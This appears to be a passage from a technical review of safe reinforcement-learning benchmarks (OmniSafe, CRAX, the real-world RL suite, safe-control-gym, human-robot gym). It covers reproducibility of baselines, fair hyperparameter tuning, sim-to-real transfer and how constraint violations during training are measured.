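OpenAI published code for its baselines along with Safety Gym. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *OmniSafe* that the code had not been updated since then and depended on a version of TensorFlow that had been obsolete for years. Their library, from the same Peking University group as Safety-Gymnasium, was meant to replace it. Many safe learning algorithms had no public code, which, according to OmniSafe's *Introduction*, led to incorrect implementations and unfair comparisons, among other problems.

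OmniSafe separates the learning algorithm from the code that connects it to the simulator. Wrappers handle routine operations such as scaling actions, normalizing sensor readings and resetting the robot. An adapter presents the task to the algorithm in a fixed form. For example, a researcher can make a policy track how much of its cost limit remains by swapping the adapter, without changing the simulator or most of the code. Researchers can therefore compare two methods that share every part except the one under study. If each method came with its own code, they could mistake a difference in action scaling for a difference in safety.

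The library also standardizes its output. It logs training in a common format and includes tools for analyzing the logs and scripts for repeating its own experiments. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives the reward and cost of 20 algorithms on 14 tasks after 10 million steps, along with default settings, raw data and logs. (On-policy algorithms learn only from data that the current policy has just collected.) The page recommends running on ordinary processors rather than graphics processors, because the published runs used ordinary ones. According to OmniSafe's *Features*, automated tests cover 97% of the code, compared with 91% for SafePO.

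Tests of this kind catch programming mistakes, but they don't establish that the default settings suit a given task. Researchers who use the library still have to judge whether a cost measures real harm, what a limit of 25 means on a new robot, and whether a method's starting policy gave it an advantage. They can also still tune their own method for weeks and compare it with methods run at OmniSafe's default settings.

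Releases of OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium appear to have slowed or stopped. Safety, a company that checks software packages for vulnerabilities, lists OmniSafe 0.5.0, from May 4, 2024, as the latest full release, along with a test version, 0.5.1b0. In mid-2026, Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium* showed that the newest release was almost three years old. Developers can fix code without issuing a release, so these lists don't prove that either project is abandoned. But as the surrounding software changes, both may become difficult to install, as OpenAI's code did. Authors who use them should report the exact version and keep a copy of the whole software environment.

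### Does the same baseline give the same result elsewhere?

Often it does not. To check SafePO, Ji and colleagues ran several algorithms in their own library, in OpenAI's original code and in Gronauer's RL-Safety-Algorithms. Each entry below gives the reward relative to PPO's, then the cost relative to the limit, so a second number above 1 means the policy exceeded the limit.

| Baseline and task | SafePO | OpenAI's code | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
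|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, Point Goal | 0.78 / 1.10 | 0.81 / 1.99 | 0.28 / 2.05 |
| CPO, Humanoid Velocity | 0.71 / 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.19 | 0.36 / 0.83 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, Point Goal | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.33 / 0.72 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, Humanoid Velocity | 0.72 / 2.38 | 0.05 / 0.01 | 0.71 / 0.79 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, Point Goal | 0.47 / 1.50 | 0.66 / 0.77 | not tested |
| PPO-Lagrangian, Humanoid Velocity | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.07 / 0.09 | not tested |

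PPO-Lagrangian exceeds the cost limit on Point Goal in SafePO, but in OpenAI's code it stays within the limit and gets a higher reward. On the humanoid, its reward differs by a factor of ten. Each entry is based on only a few seeds, so luck may explain some of the smaller gaps but is unlikely to explain the tenfold one. Ji and colleagues concluded that SafePO matches or beats the other libraries, partly based on the ratio of average reward to average cost. That ratio improves as cost falls further below the limit, whereas a CMDP only requires cost to stay within the limit.

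SafePO and OmniSafe come from the same group and agree much better, at least on reward. On Point Goal, CPO earned a reward of 20.5 in both, with costs of 27.4 and 28.8. But FOCOPS, which keeps each updated policy close to the previous one while limiting its cost, passed on Car Goal in SafePO with a cost of 23.2 and failed in OmniSafe with 31.7. The OmniSafe cost had a standard deviation of 93.5, so neither result is strong evidence of whether FOCOPS stays within the cost limit.

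Even ordinary PPO scores differently across libraries. On the ant's velocity task, it scored 4,296 in OmniSafe, compared with 2,607 in Tianshou and 1,781 in Stable-Baselines3, two widely used general libraries. On the half-cheetah (a flat, two-legged runner), OmniSafe had the lowest score of the three. OmniSafe also lists a PPO score of 5,978 for the ant after 10 million steps. The two OmniSafe scores presumably differ because the comparison with other libraries used shorter runs.

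Tomilin and colleagues made the most careful check, comparing PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX and in OmniSafe. They chose the ant's velocity task because both suites define it almost identically, matched the episode length and speed limit, and trained for 2 million steps with ten seeds. Both versions reached a reward near 3,000 with costs fluctuating around 25, but CRAX got there after about 1 million steps and OmniSafe after about 1.9 million. CRAX also exceeded the limit by less along the way. The versions differed in network size, optimizer settings, contact physics and the way they kept actions within range. Two implementations of the same algorithm can therefore reach similar final performance but violate the limit to different degrees during training.

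A baseline score copied from another paper is therefore weak evidence. Authors should rerun the baseline in their own setup, name the library and version, and check that it roughly reproduces a published result before comparing other methods with it.

### CRAX: more runs, closer calls

CRAX, released in June 2026, runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. Safety-Gymnasium is faster when only a few copies of a task run at once, but it levels off between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second. CRAX keeps speeding up with thousands of copies. It peaks at about 340,000 steps per second for a humanoid and about a million for simpler robots, or 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed close to a year.

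There are eight tasks, each with three levels. In three navigation tasks, a Point robot must reach goals, push a block or circle inside a boundary. In the other five, a humanoid must obey a speed limit or crouch under a low ceiling, a two-legged walker must step around hazards, a six-legged "spider" must keep certain feet off the ground, and a two-joint arm must reach a target without crossing marked areas. The seven safe methods and PPO each trained for 500 million steps on every task and level, with ten seeds (a number chosen after a separate study of how results vary).

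A method wins a task at a given level if it has the highest reward among those with an average cost below 25. The table counts wins and safe results over all 24 combinations.

| Method | How it handles cost | Wins | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is over the limit | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Keeps updates small while limiting expected cost | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Improves reward when under the limit, otherwise cuts cost | 3 | 58% |
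| PPO-Lagrangian | Learns the size of the penalty | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the learned penalty with a feedback controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts the cost from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Sauté | Tells the policy how much of the limit remains | 1 | 25% |

P3O ranked first most often but exceeded the limit in seven of the 24 cases. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 23 but usually got little reward. On Level 3 of Goal, PPO-Lagrangian scored 7, compared with 56 for P3O. No method was best on every task. FOCOPS, for example, did well at navigation and reaching but barely learned to make the walker or the spider move.

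The individual scores make the percentages look less decisive. PPO-Lagrangian's one failure was an average cost of 25.3, just over the limit of 25. P3O's worst cost was 29.0, while PPO-Sauté reached 294 on one task, and the table counts both as unsafe. On Level 1 of Goal, PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS earned a higher reward, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 exceeded the limit. That difference of 0.2 in cost is too small to be a good reason to choose one robot over another. Whether the limit is "below 25" or "at most 25" can also matter, because OmniSafe includes methods designed to end an episode early when it becomes unsafe, and their average cost on several tasks is exactly 25.00.

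Some wins are also weak evidence of ability. P3O won the hardest spider task with a reward of 0.1, while PPO, which ignores the constraint, earned 15.6. P3O's spider had a low constraint cost because it hardly went anywhere, and the same was true of the spiders trained with most other safe methods.

PPO, which ignores the cost, still averaged below the limit of 25 on Level 1 of the low-ceiling task (20.2) and on Levels 1 and 2 of the walker task (15.0 and 21.8). Staying below the limit there therefore doesn't show that a method can handle constraints. Both of PPO's wins came from these cases. Safety Gym's formula for normalized violation would also fail on them because PPO's excess cost is zero. The denominator would fall to $10^{-6}$, and a method with a cost of 26 would score a million.

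Benchmark designers could easily screen out such tasks by running an unconstrained algorithm first and, if it stays within the cost limit, tightening the limit or dropping the task. Reporting how far each method is from the limit, with its uncertainty, would show which results are too close to call. Readers can check CRAX's verdicts only because its detailed tables already give the average costs.

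### Tuning every method equally

CRAX was fast enough for Tomilin and colleagues to test how much their ranking depended on settings. PPO's clip range setting limits how much the learner can gain from changing an action's probability in one update. Their main experiments used 0.3, a default inherited from software tuned for walking tasks without constraints.

On Level 1 of the pushing task, lowering this setting to 0.1 raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81. This put them ahead of FOCOPS, which doesn't use the setting and had been leading with 50. The best FOCOPS score under any configuration in the published sweeps was 71, from a run of 500 million steps. The other pushing results came from shorter runs of 300 million steps with three seeds. On the reaching task, the same change raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 38 to 109, close to FOCOPS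 at 113. The conclusion that PPO-Lagrangian is safe but earns little reward therefore depends partly on this setting.

Cost was much less sensitive, and PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed close to the limit under most settings. Reward depended mainly on general learning settings, such as the clip range and how strongly the algorithm encourages random actions. Settings specific to each safety mechanism usually mattered less. The main exception was PPO-Sauté, which either failed to enforce the limit or learned almost nothing, depending on one of these settings.

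Identical settings therefore don't guarantee a fair comparison. GUARD fixes the learning settings that all methods share and tunes only those specific to each method. This is less risky because its methods all build on TRPO, so a bad shared setting should hurt them in similar ways, but the CRAX result suggests that the fixed settings may matter more than the tuned ones. In comparisons between libraries, the problem is that settings differ. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* warns that Stable-Baselines3 uses settings chosen for each task, while OmniSafe uses one set for all tasks.

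Comparisons are fairer when researchers test the same number of configurations for every method, including the new one, drawn from ranges fixed beforehand. They then use the same rule to choose each method's best configuration, such as the highest reward among those that satisfy the safety limit, and rerun it with new seeds to get the reported result. Publishing the scores with default settings as well would show how much of an improvement came from tuning.

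Tuning on hardware takes a lot of robot time. The shared-settings sweep for PPO-Lagrangian covered 11 configurations with three seeds each, or 33 runs per task. At 80 minutes per run, as on the Open Ant, that would be 44 hours of walking for one method on one task, and every fall would happen on the physical robot. Violations during tuning on a robot should count toward the method's total violations. If the team tunes in a simulator instead, the simulator is prior knowledge, and each baseline should have the same access to it.

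### From simulated points and walkers to robots

None of the papers introducing Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium, GUARD and CRAX tests its ranking on a physical robot. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over well to complex real applications and leave the transfer to hardware for future work. GUARD's developers plan to add more realistic robot models.

The simulated robots differ from real ones in ways that matter for safety. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo to stay upright even when it acts at random. GUARD holds its two-legged walker's torso at a fixed height, and its drone hovers when the controls are at zero. These choices let researchers study navigation without first solving balance, but they remove falls and crashes, which are among the main ways walking robots and drones break. In CRAX, several robots can fall, which ends the episode. The walker task assigns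 a cost to falling, but the humanoid's speed-limit task does not. A humanoid that falls early in that task has fewer steps in which to exceed the limit, so falling can lower its measured cost.

Perception is also easier in Safety Gym, because the default sensors report hazards, vases and goals through separate channels, so the robot doesn't have to tell them apart. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced such readings with small camera images, rewards fell and the limit became harder to satisfy. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, even without constraints.

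Most of the costs penalize forbidden places, speeds and postures. They are poor measures of the force of a collision, the wear on a gearbox or the chance of injuring someone. Entering a hazard circle, for example, has no physical effect.

Many real projects start from a policy trained in simulation. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO without constraints on four of the hardest tasks, then used its policy as the starting point for safe methods. This helped only on the walker task. On the reaching task, every method except FOCOPS finished over the limit. A competent starting policy may have to unlearn unsafe behavior, which would be a serious drawback on a robot.

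These suites are still useful for ruling methods out. An algorithm that can't stay within a limit after 500 million simulated steps with perfect sensors is unlikely to do so on a robot with 40,000. The suites also show how a method responds to a tighter limit or a different learning setting, much more cheaply than hardware experiments can. A high rank is weaker evidence of how a method will perform on a real robot. Tests on point robots show how a method trades progress against avoidance, but not whether a real machine will survive the training. Even a simulation of the same robot can rank policies wrongly, as Lupu and colleagues found with the Open Ant.

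## The real-world RL suite and safe-control-gym

In Safety Gym's standard tasks, sensors and motors work without delay or faults, and a robot's body stays the same from one episode to the next. The real-world RL suite, which researchers at Google and DeepMind released in 2020, adds delays, noise and changes in the robot's body to simulated tasks. Safe-control-gym, which a University of Toronto laboratory released in 2021, also adds disturbances, but its main contribution is a set of equations for how each robot moves. Control theory methods, unlike most reinforcement learning methods, need such equations, so providing them lets researchers test both kinds of method on the same task.

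### Nine obstacles, eight of them in software

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built the real-world RL suite around nine challenges that they believed were keeping reinforcement learning out of practical use:

1. Learning on the real system from little data.
2. Delays in sensors, motors or rewards.
3. Large numbers of sensor readings and controls.
4. Constraints that the system should never, or rarely, violate.
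5. Conditions that the learner can't observe or that change over time, such as a worn joint.
6. Rewards that combine several goals or describe them badly.
7. Choosing actions fast enough for the machine.
8. Learning from recorded logs alone.
9. Explaining the policy to the people who operate the system.

The suite covers all but the last. It takes eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies, and puts a layer of software between the body and the learner. The tasks use a two-legged walker, a quadruped, a humanoid and a cart-pole (a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it).

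A buffer in that layer creates the delays. With a three-step action delay, a command chosen at step 10 reaches the motors at step 13. With a three-step observation delay, the readings that arrive at step 13 describe the robot at step 10. The layer can also add random noise to commands and readings, freeze a sensor at its last value for several steps, or replace its reading with zero.

The suite changes the dynamics by altering a physical property between episodes, such as the length of the pole, the damping of a joint or the friction of the ground. It may draw each new value at random from a range, or increase the value gradually to a maximum and then reset it, much like a part wearing out and being replaced.

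The experiments used two learners. D4PG picks a single action and adds noise to explore, while DMPO draws its actions from a probability distribution. Each trained for 30,000 episodes with five seeds on four tasks: cart-pole swing-up and walking with each of the other three bodies. The scores average the last 100 episodes and generally come from the exploring policy, not a separate test version.

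To measure how much a learner loses before it becomes competent, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues used a form of regret:

$$\frac{1}{R^*}\left[K R^* - \sum_{i=0}^{K} R_i\right].$$

$R_i$ is the return in episode $i$, $K$ is the episode at which the learner converges, and $R^*$ is the average return at the end of training for the best learner on that task. If the best policy earns 900 per episode and a learner earns 450 in each of 1,000 episodes before converging, the learner has lost as much reward as the best policy earns in 500 episodes, so its regret is 500 episodes. D4PG had lower regret than DMPO on all four tasks. Regret measures only lost reward, so a learner can have low regret and still break many constraints.

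The paper is inconsistent about a companion measure, for instability after convergence. The text defines it as the share of later episodes that fall below a threshold, but the formula counts those at or above the threshold. The results section describes DMPO as less stable than D4PG on most tasks, and the conclusion describes it as more stable. Anyone who reuses the measure should state whether it counts episodes below the threshold or those at or above it.

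### Yes/no constraints, and learners that ignored them

The suite's constraints concern the robot's own body more than Safety Gym's do, where most costs depend on places and objects in an arena. The walker, quadruped and humanoid must stay upright and keep within limits on joint angles and speeds. The quadruped and humanoid also have a limit on the force at their feet, and the humanoid has limits on the force at its head and torso to detect dangerous falls. These constraints are closer to the causes of hardware damage than Safety Gym's circular hazard areas are.

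The cart-pole has three constraints. Let $x$ be the cart's position on the track and $\theta$ the pole's angle from upright. The constraints are

$$x_l < x < x_r, \qquad \ddot{x} < A_{\max}, \qquad |\theta| > \theta_L \;\text{ or }\; \dot{\theta} < \dot{\theta}_V .$$

The cart must stay between two points on the track, and its acceleration must stay below a maximum. The remaining constraint limits the pole's angular speed only within an angle $\theta_L$ of upright, because the pole has to move fast to swing up but overshoots if it is moving fast near the top. As printed, the limits on acceleration and angular speed apply in only one direction, so a study that uses them should check how the code handles the other direction.

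At each step the suite returns one true-or-false value per constraint. Researchers can count violations or pass the values to the learner as extra sensor readings. One setting, the safety coefficient, controls how strict all the constraints are. At 1 the default limits apply, and they tighten as the coefficient falls toward 0, where the task is probably unsolvable. Two papers that report violations "on the cart-pole task" may therefore have used quite different limits, so papers should report the coefficient with every count. The true-or-false values don't show how severe a violation is, but the example code turns on an option to log the safety variables as well.

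Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested coefficients of 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Violations rose as the limits tightened, and they clustered at particular moments in an episode, such as when the cart was swinging back and forth to raise the pole. Both learners ignored the constraints in this experiment, so the counts measure how often ordinary learning breaks each rule. That makes them a useful reference level, like PPO's costs in Safety Gym, but not a comparison of safe exploration methods.

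A further experiment did give the learners a reason to comply. With the safety coefficient fixed at 0.5, the reward became

$$r_m = (1-\alpha)\, r_b + \alpha\, r_c ,$$

where $r_b$ is the ordinary task reward and $r_c$ is the number of constraints satisfied at that step. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 quickly reduced violations, but a high value damaged performance on the task. This is the fixed-penalty approach that the CMDP was meant to replace, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues called it naive. It still gives later researchers a simple baseline, provided they try several values of $\alpha$ and not just one that happens to do badly.

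### Small difficulties that add up

The real-world RL suite's main benchmark combines delays, noise, faulty sensors, varying physical properties and irrelevant extra readings at three difficulty levels. On Easy, commands and readings each arrive 3 steps late and rewards 10 steps late. Each sensor has a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for a step, and the pole's length varies between 0.9 and 1.1 times its normal value. On Hard, commands and readings each arrive 9 steps late and rewards 40 steps late. Each sensor has a 10% chance of failing for 10 steps, and the pole's length varies between 0.5 and 2.3 times its normal value.

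Each entry gives D4PG's average score, then DMPO's. A perfect policy would score about 1,000.

| Task | No added difficulty | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 860 / 859 | 482 / 464 | 175 / 156 | 108 / 138 |
| Walker | 983 / 978 | 514 / 474 | 75 / 65 | 60 / 63 |
| Quadruped | 999 / 998 | 788 / 568 | 268 / 180 | 281 / 145 |
| Humanoid | 934 / 788 | 103 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

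The Easy settings left the learners close to their best scores when applied one at a time, but combining them cut the cart-pole score by almost half and stopped DMPO's humanoid from walking. The quadruped's performance dropped least, probably because four legs make it stable. The ranking of the two learners is less certain than the drop in their scores. For example, DMPO's score of 568 on the Easy quadruped task has a standard deviation of 211.

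The combined benchmark leaves out the safety constraints, so its scores don't measure how delays affect violations. The effect could be large. If a cart moves at 1 meter per second under a controller that runs at 50 steps per second, and readings and commands are each 3 steps late, the cart travels 12 centimeters before it can respond to a sensor reading. A safety filter designed for undelayed readings would brake too late. The software can combine delays with constraints, as its example code does with an action delay of 20 steps. Researchers can therefore build a benchmark for safe exploration under realistic faults from existing parts, but they would have to agree on the settings.

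Learning from logs would avoid exploration altogether. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tried this with data from policies at roughly 75% of full performance. A method designed for recorded data did reasonably well on the walker and quadruped but failed on the cart-pole and humanoid, and D4PG failed on all four. They also observed that violations are likely to be very rare in logs from real systems, so a learner may have no examples of what it is supposed to avoid.

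### One test for two research communities

Reinforcement learning programs usually connect to a simulator through the Gym interface, which passes only actions, sensor readings and rewards. That is enough for PPO, which learns by trying actions, but a controller that plans ahead needs the equations of motion to predict each action's effect. If a benchmark didn't provide these equations, control researchers would have to write their own models of it, and these models could differ slightly.

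Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, extended the interface to supply those equations. Their suite has a cart-pole and two simplified quadrotors, which are drones with four propellers. One quadrotor moves only up and down, and the other also moves sideways and tilts. The tasks are to hold a position or follow a path. The equation for the vertical quadrotor is

$$\ddot{z} = \frac{T}{m} - g ,$$

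where $z$ is the height, $T$ the total thrust, $m$ the mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The software stores such equations in symbolic form, as formulas that a program can differentiate and optimize. A controller can read them at the start of each episode, and a learner such as PPO can ignore them.

Performance also has a common scale. Control methods typically minimize a quadratic penalty,

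$$J^Q = \tfrac12 \sum_{i=0}^{L} (x_i - x_i^{\text{ref}})^{\top} Q\, (x_i - x_i^{\text{ref}}) + \tfrac12 \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} (u_i - u_i^{\text{ref}})^{\top} R\, (u_i - u_i^{\text{ref}}) ,$$

which grows as the state $x_i$ moves away from the target path and as the control input $u_i$ moves away from its reference value. The matrices $Q$ and $R$ set how much each kind of error matters. For reinforcement learning, the suite simply uses $-J^Q$ as the total reward.

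Each safety constraint has the form

$$c^j(x_i, u_i) \le 0 \quad \text{for every step } i .$$

To keep a drone below 2 meters, for example, one would set $c = z - 2$. At a height of 1.8 meters, $c$ is −0.2, so the drone has 20 centimeters to spare. At 2.1 meters, $c$ is 0.1, so the drone is 10 centimeters over the limit. Evaluators can therefore measure near misses and the severity of violations, as well as count violations. A planner can use the same formula to choose its actions, so the controller and the scorer apply the same limit. Constraints can also limit inputs, such as a motor's thrust.

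Researchers can randomize a robot's starting state, mass or length, add noise or sudden spikes to its commands and sensor readings, and push it with simulated wind. Configuration files record the settings, so another lab can test a different method under the same disturbances.

### Four ways to keep a cart on its track

Yuan and colleagues compared methods that handle safety in very different ways.

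GP-MPC combines model predictive control (MPC) with a Gaussian process (GP). MPC uses the equations to plan a short sequence of actions that respects the constraints, carries out only the first action, and then plans again. The GP, a statistical method that estimates its own uncertainty, learns where the equations are wrong. Suppose a drone has a mass of 1 kilogram but the equations use 1.5. At a thrust of 14.7 newtons, they predict that the drone will hover, but it accelerates upward at 4.9 meters per second squared. The GP learns this error and corrects later predictions. Where the GP is uncertain, MPC keeps the drone farther from its limits.

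A control barrier function (CBF) is the basis for a safety filter. It assigns each state a number $h(x)$ that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The filter makes the smallest change to a proposed action that ensures

$$\dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x) ,$$

so $h$ can fall only slowly as it nears zero. In a simple case where $h$ is the distance to the end of the track and $\gamma$ is 2 per second, a cart may approach at 1 meter per second from half a meter away but only at 0.2 meters per second from 10 centimeters. Calculating $\dot{h}$ requires the equations of motion. In the version tested, a neural network learned to correct the errors that a wrong model causes.

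PPO with a safety layer also filters actions but needs no equations. Before the main training, neural networks learn how actions affect each constraint. The layer then stays fixed. When it predicts that an action will break a constraint, it substitutes a nearby action. Plain PPO served as a baseline.

GP-MPC and the CBF started with equations whose parameters were "overestimated by 150%", which could mean 1.5 or 2.5 times the true values. The results on the cart-pole balancing task were roughly as follows.

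| Method | Dynamics model at the start | Data needed | Time in violation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-MPC | Equations with wrong parameters | Little | Low |
| CBF filter | Equations with wrong parameters | Little | Similar to GP-MPC |
| PPO with safety layer | None | Much more | Similar to GP-MPC |
| PPO | None | Much more | Higher |

GP-MPC controlled the cart-pole much like a standard controller with the correct parameters. It reached its best performance with at most about a tenth of the data that PPO and SAC (another widely used learning algorithm) needed. PPO eventually performed about as well on both the cart-pole and the quadrotor. On a robot, though, needing ten times the data could mean many more violations before reaching the same final violation rate.

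In another test, the quadrotor had to follow a path that went outside the permitted area, so no method could both track it perfectly and stay safe. GP-MPC met the constraints by giving up some tracking accuracy. PPO with a safety layer reduced violations but did not balance tracking and safety well.

The robustness results were more mixed. Changing the pole's length affected the model-based controllers less than it affected PPO, although training PPO on poles of varying length helped. RAP, a reinforcement learning method that trains against simulated opponents, performed well with noisy commands but less well with a different pole. Noise may have hampered GP-MPC because the controller updated its commands less often to save computing time. Robustness scores depend on the disturbance, so a study that tests only one kind of disturbance can easily favor the method it proposes.

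### Was the comparison fair to PPO?

GP-MPC started with the equations of a prior model, while PPO had to learn everything from experience. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in how much data the methods needed is "largely the result of knowing a reasonable a priori model". Before any training, GP-MPC performed at a level that PPO and SAC reached only after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience, so that head start can't be due to better learning.

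The model's error was easy to learn because the equations had the right form and only the parameters were off. In the drone example, the error in predicted acceleration (in meters per second squared) is exactly one third of the thrust (in newtons), a linear relationship that a few measurements can determine. For a physical drone, the equations themselves are also wrong, because they leave out effects such as turbulence near the ground, flexing parts and motor delays. These errors are harder to learn, and a test in a simulator that closely follows the textbook equations hardly includes them.

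PPO was also at a disadvantage because Yuan and colleagues did not try to find its best settings. They mention that larger batches of data made its learning more stable. They also attribute some of the differences in behavior to the methods' different objectives, so the shared scale did not make the task fully equal across methods.

On the other hand, the equations for a cart-pole or a drone are in textbooks. For someone who has a rough model and wants to limit violations, the comparison reasonably supports using it. The comparison is much weaker evidence about which algorithm learns better, and it doesn't carry over to robots whose dynamics are hard to write down, such as a hand manipulating soft objects.

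*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes what different families of methods need before they start. Angela Schoellig also co-authored safe-control-gym. A simplified part of the paper's overview shows how prior knowledge, data and guarantees are related.

| Family | What someone must supply | Data | Possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free reinforcement learning | Reward, states and actions | A great deal | None built in |
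| Model-based reinforcement learning | The same, with optional structure for the model | Usually less | Safety, with added filters or similar tools |
| Control with a Gaussian process | Assumptions about the dynamics and noise, optionally equations | Recorded inputs and states | Constraints hold with a stated probability |
| Imitation learning | An expert to copy | Recorded expert behavior | Constraints hold, with safety margins |
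| Automatic tuning of a controller | The controller's structure | A few trials on hardware | Whatever the structure provides |

Automatic tuning is the extreme case. In an example by Schoellig and colleagues, a program adjusted one parameter of a pole-balancing controller and found a nearly optimal value after five 30-second trials. It needed only two and a half minutes of data because the designer had already solved most of the problem, so comparing that figure with PPO's would reveal little about the two learning methods.

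A fairer experiment would vary the prior knowledge separately from the algorithm. PPO could train in a simulator with the same wrong parameters that GP-MPC received, then continue on the correct system. GP-MPC could be tested with several starting models, from an accurate one to one that lacks an important force. Safe-control-gym suits this experiment because it can supply a model with any chosen error. If GP-MPC still needed far less data than the pre-trained PPO, its advantage would probably come from how it learns and plans, whereas if the gap closed, the advantage probably came from the prior model.

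Tests that add a filter to a single learner need the same care. Schoellig and colleagues trained DQN, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, to swing up a cart-pole with and without a CBF filter. The filtered version kept the cart within its limits and reached high returns with fewer steps of experience. This is a good test of the filter because the learner is the same in both cases, but some of the improvement comes from the equations inside the filter.

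### Human-robot gym puts the shield in the test

Another way to equalize prior knowledge about safety is to give every method the same filter. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023) does this for robot arms that work beside people. It has eight simulated tasks, including handing over objects, lifting a load together and hammering, and a choice of seven robots. The simulated people replay motion-capture recordings of real people. When a simulated person has to wait for the robot, the software plays the recording slightly forward and backward so that the figure doesn't freeze.

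The filter, called SaRA shield, works inside the simulator at a finer time scale than the policy. A policy's action might last 200 milliseconds, which is long enough for a person to move into the way. The shield therefore divides each action into shorter steps, 25 in the main experiments. At every step it does the following:

1. It plans one step of the intended movement, followed by a maneuver that brings the arm to a complete stop.
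2. It calculates all the places that the arm and the person could reach in that time.
3. If the plan is safe, the arm takes the step.
4. If not, the arm follows the last stopping maneuver that passed the check.

Because the arm starts in a safe state and always has a verified way to stop, the guarantee holds from one step to the next. But it depends on accurate measurements of the person and a correct bound on how fast people can move.

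The shield has two modes. For most tasks, it stops the arm before any contact. For handovers, which require contact, it slows the arm to 5 millimeters per second before the arm can touch the person. A simpler check handles collisions with tables or the robot's own body by drawing random replacement actions until it finds a safe one.

Because the shield handles people's safety, the methods are compared on how well they complete the task. Thumm and colleagues tested SAC, alone and with three kinds of help from a hand-written expert controller, on six tasks with five seeds. The methods solved reaching and pick-and-place, partly solved lifting and handing an object to a person, and failed at taking an object from a person and at collaborative stacking. On pick-and-place, rewarding the learner for choosing actions similar to the expert's raised its success rate to nearly 100%, higher than the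 expert's own. Prior knowledge therefore still affected how the methods compared, but it was knowledge about the task rather than about safety.

This design suits a laboratory that will keep the shield on its real robot. As with other safety filters, a run without dangerous contact doesn't show how the policy would behave without the shield.

### Later releases and flights on real drones

The real-world RL suite was last updated in August 2020, less than five months after it appeared online, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Real-World RL Benchmark Suite*, a March 2025 record of the code. By then the developers had added a less thoroughly tested robot arm and published datasets for learning from logs. One of the examples needs a version of TensorFlow from 2019, so a new user will probably need to fix some code. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library of 17 algorithms designed to withstand differences between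 simulation and reality, still cites the suite among related benchmarks.

Ecosyste.ms' *safe-control-gym* page lists five releases, and the benchmark's documentation now includes a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions, a set of safety filters and support for faster planning software. Separate branches preserve the code used in the original papers, so researchers should still be able to repeat the published experiments despite later changes. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) judged safe-control-gym the most suitable benchmark for such methods, which makes sense because they depend on equations and explicit constraints.

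Speed is a weakness of safe-control-gym. In the developers' own test on a laptop processor, the quadrotor simulation ran at 7.6 times real time with constraints and disturbances on, or about 380 control steps per second. At that rate, a run of 500 million steps, the length used in CRAX, would take about two weeks. Safe-control-gym is therefore better suited to methods that learn from little data than to large comparisons of model-free algorithms. For simulation on graphics processors, Gitpedia's *Gym pybullet drones* points users to Crazyflow, a newer simulator hosted by the same group on GitHub.

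The suite also became the basis for a drone competition in 2022, and researchers have tested related work on hardware. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), whose first author is the most active contributor to safe-control-gym's code, trained policies in simulation with a safety filter. The team then tested each configuration in five flights on a Crazyflie drone, which had to fly a figure eight twice in 15 seconds. Using the filter during training greatly reduced violations in that phase, and it improved returns by a larger proportion on the real drone than in simulation.

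Thumm and colleagues likewise report that a policy trained in human-robot gym worked in real human-robot settings. In both cases, the policies were trained in simulation and then tested on hardware. The flights are good evidence that the drone policies transfer, but all the violations that the filter prevented during training were simulated.

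## Measuring violations while the robot learns

A cost signal gives one number per time step, and a training run can last millions of steps. To compare runs, researchers have to summarize those numbers with a few measures, and two runs that score the same on one measure can differ widely on another.

Suppose two hypothetical runs each have 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. An unsafe step has a cost of 1, and any other step has a cost of 0. In run A, every episode has a total cost of 25. In run B, each of the first 500 episodes has a total cost of 50, and the rest have a total cost of 0.

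### Totals and rates

The simplest measure is the total number of violations. If $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $N$ is the number of steps in the whole training run, the number of unsafe steps is

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[c_t > 0].$$

Runs A and B both have a total of 25,000. A total is the measure closest to what a laboratory pays for in broken parts, and later good behavior can't reduce it. But it doesn't measure severity, and it means little without the length of the run. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) uses a total as its safety measure, adding up all the cost incurred while training on a task and dividing by the number of times the learner visited that task.

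Dividing the number of unsafe steps by $N$ gives the share of time in violation, which is 2.5% for both runs. The cost rate uses the cost itself instead of the count:

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t .$$

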